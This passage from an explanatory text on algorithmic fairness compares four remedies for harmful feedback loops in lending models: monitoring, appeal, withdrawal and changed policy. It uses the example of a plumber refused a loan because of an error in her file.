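An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. But a rejected applicant sees only her own result, and to prove a pattern she needs figures for everyone else. Federal investigators were often much better placed to get them. Enforcement against deliberate discrimination remains a federal priority, so an employer that sets a lower threshold for women to offset systems bias may face more legal risk than one that leaves the disparity alone.

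### Where each remedy breaks a loop

The plumber's case shows how the remedies differ. The bank refused her because of a mistake in her file, and it now uses her lower income to judge her next application and train its next model.

| Remedy | Link it can break | Effect in the lending example | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None directly | The bank learns that people it refused come back poorer | The loop, until somebody acts |
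| Appeal | From a wrong record to a decision or a training label | The plumber corrects her file before she loses the van | Harm from accurate records, and errors that nobody challenges |
| Withdrawal | From the score to the decision | The bank stops using the model | Her lower income, and any bias among the staff who take over |
| Changed policy | From the decision to the person's circumstances | The bank offers a smaller loan, or a public fund helps her buy the van | Wrong records, unless the bank also corrects them |

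Timing matters for all four. An appeal that takes a year may correct the plumber's file only after her business has failed, when the low income on her next application will be accurate. Withdrawing the model then would not restore her income either.

Changing the policy is the only one of the four options that can reduce an inequality that existed before the model. Giving more support to Austria's lowest-scoring jobseekers, or more money to Wisconsin's five struggling schools, would have required authority over the budget, which the people who build and correct models rarely have.
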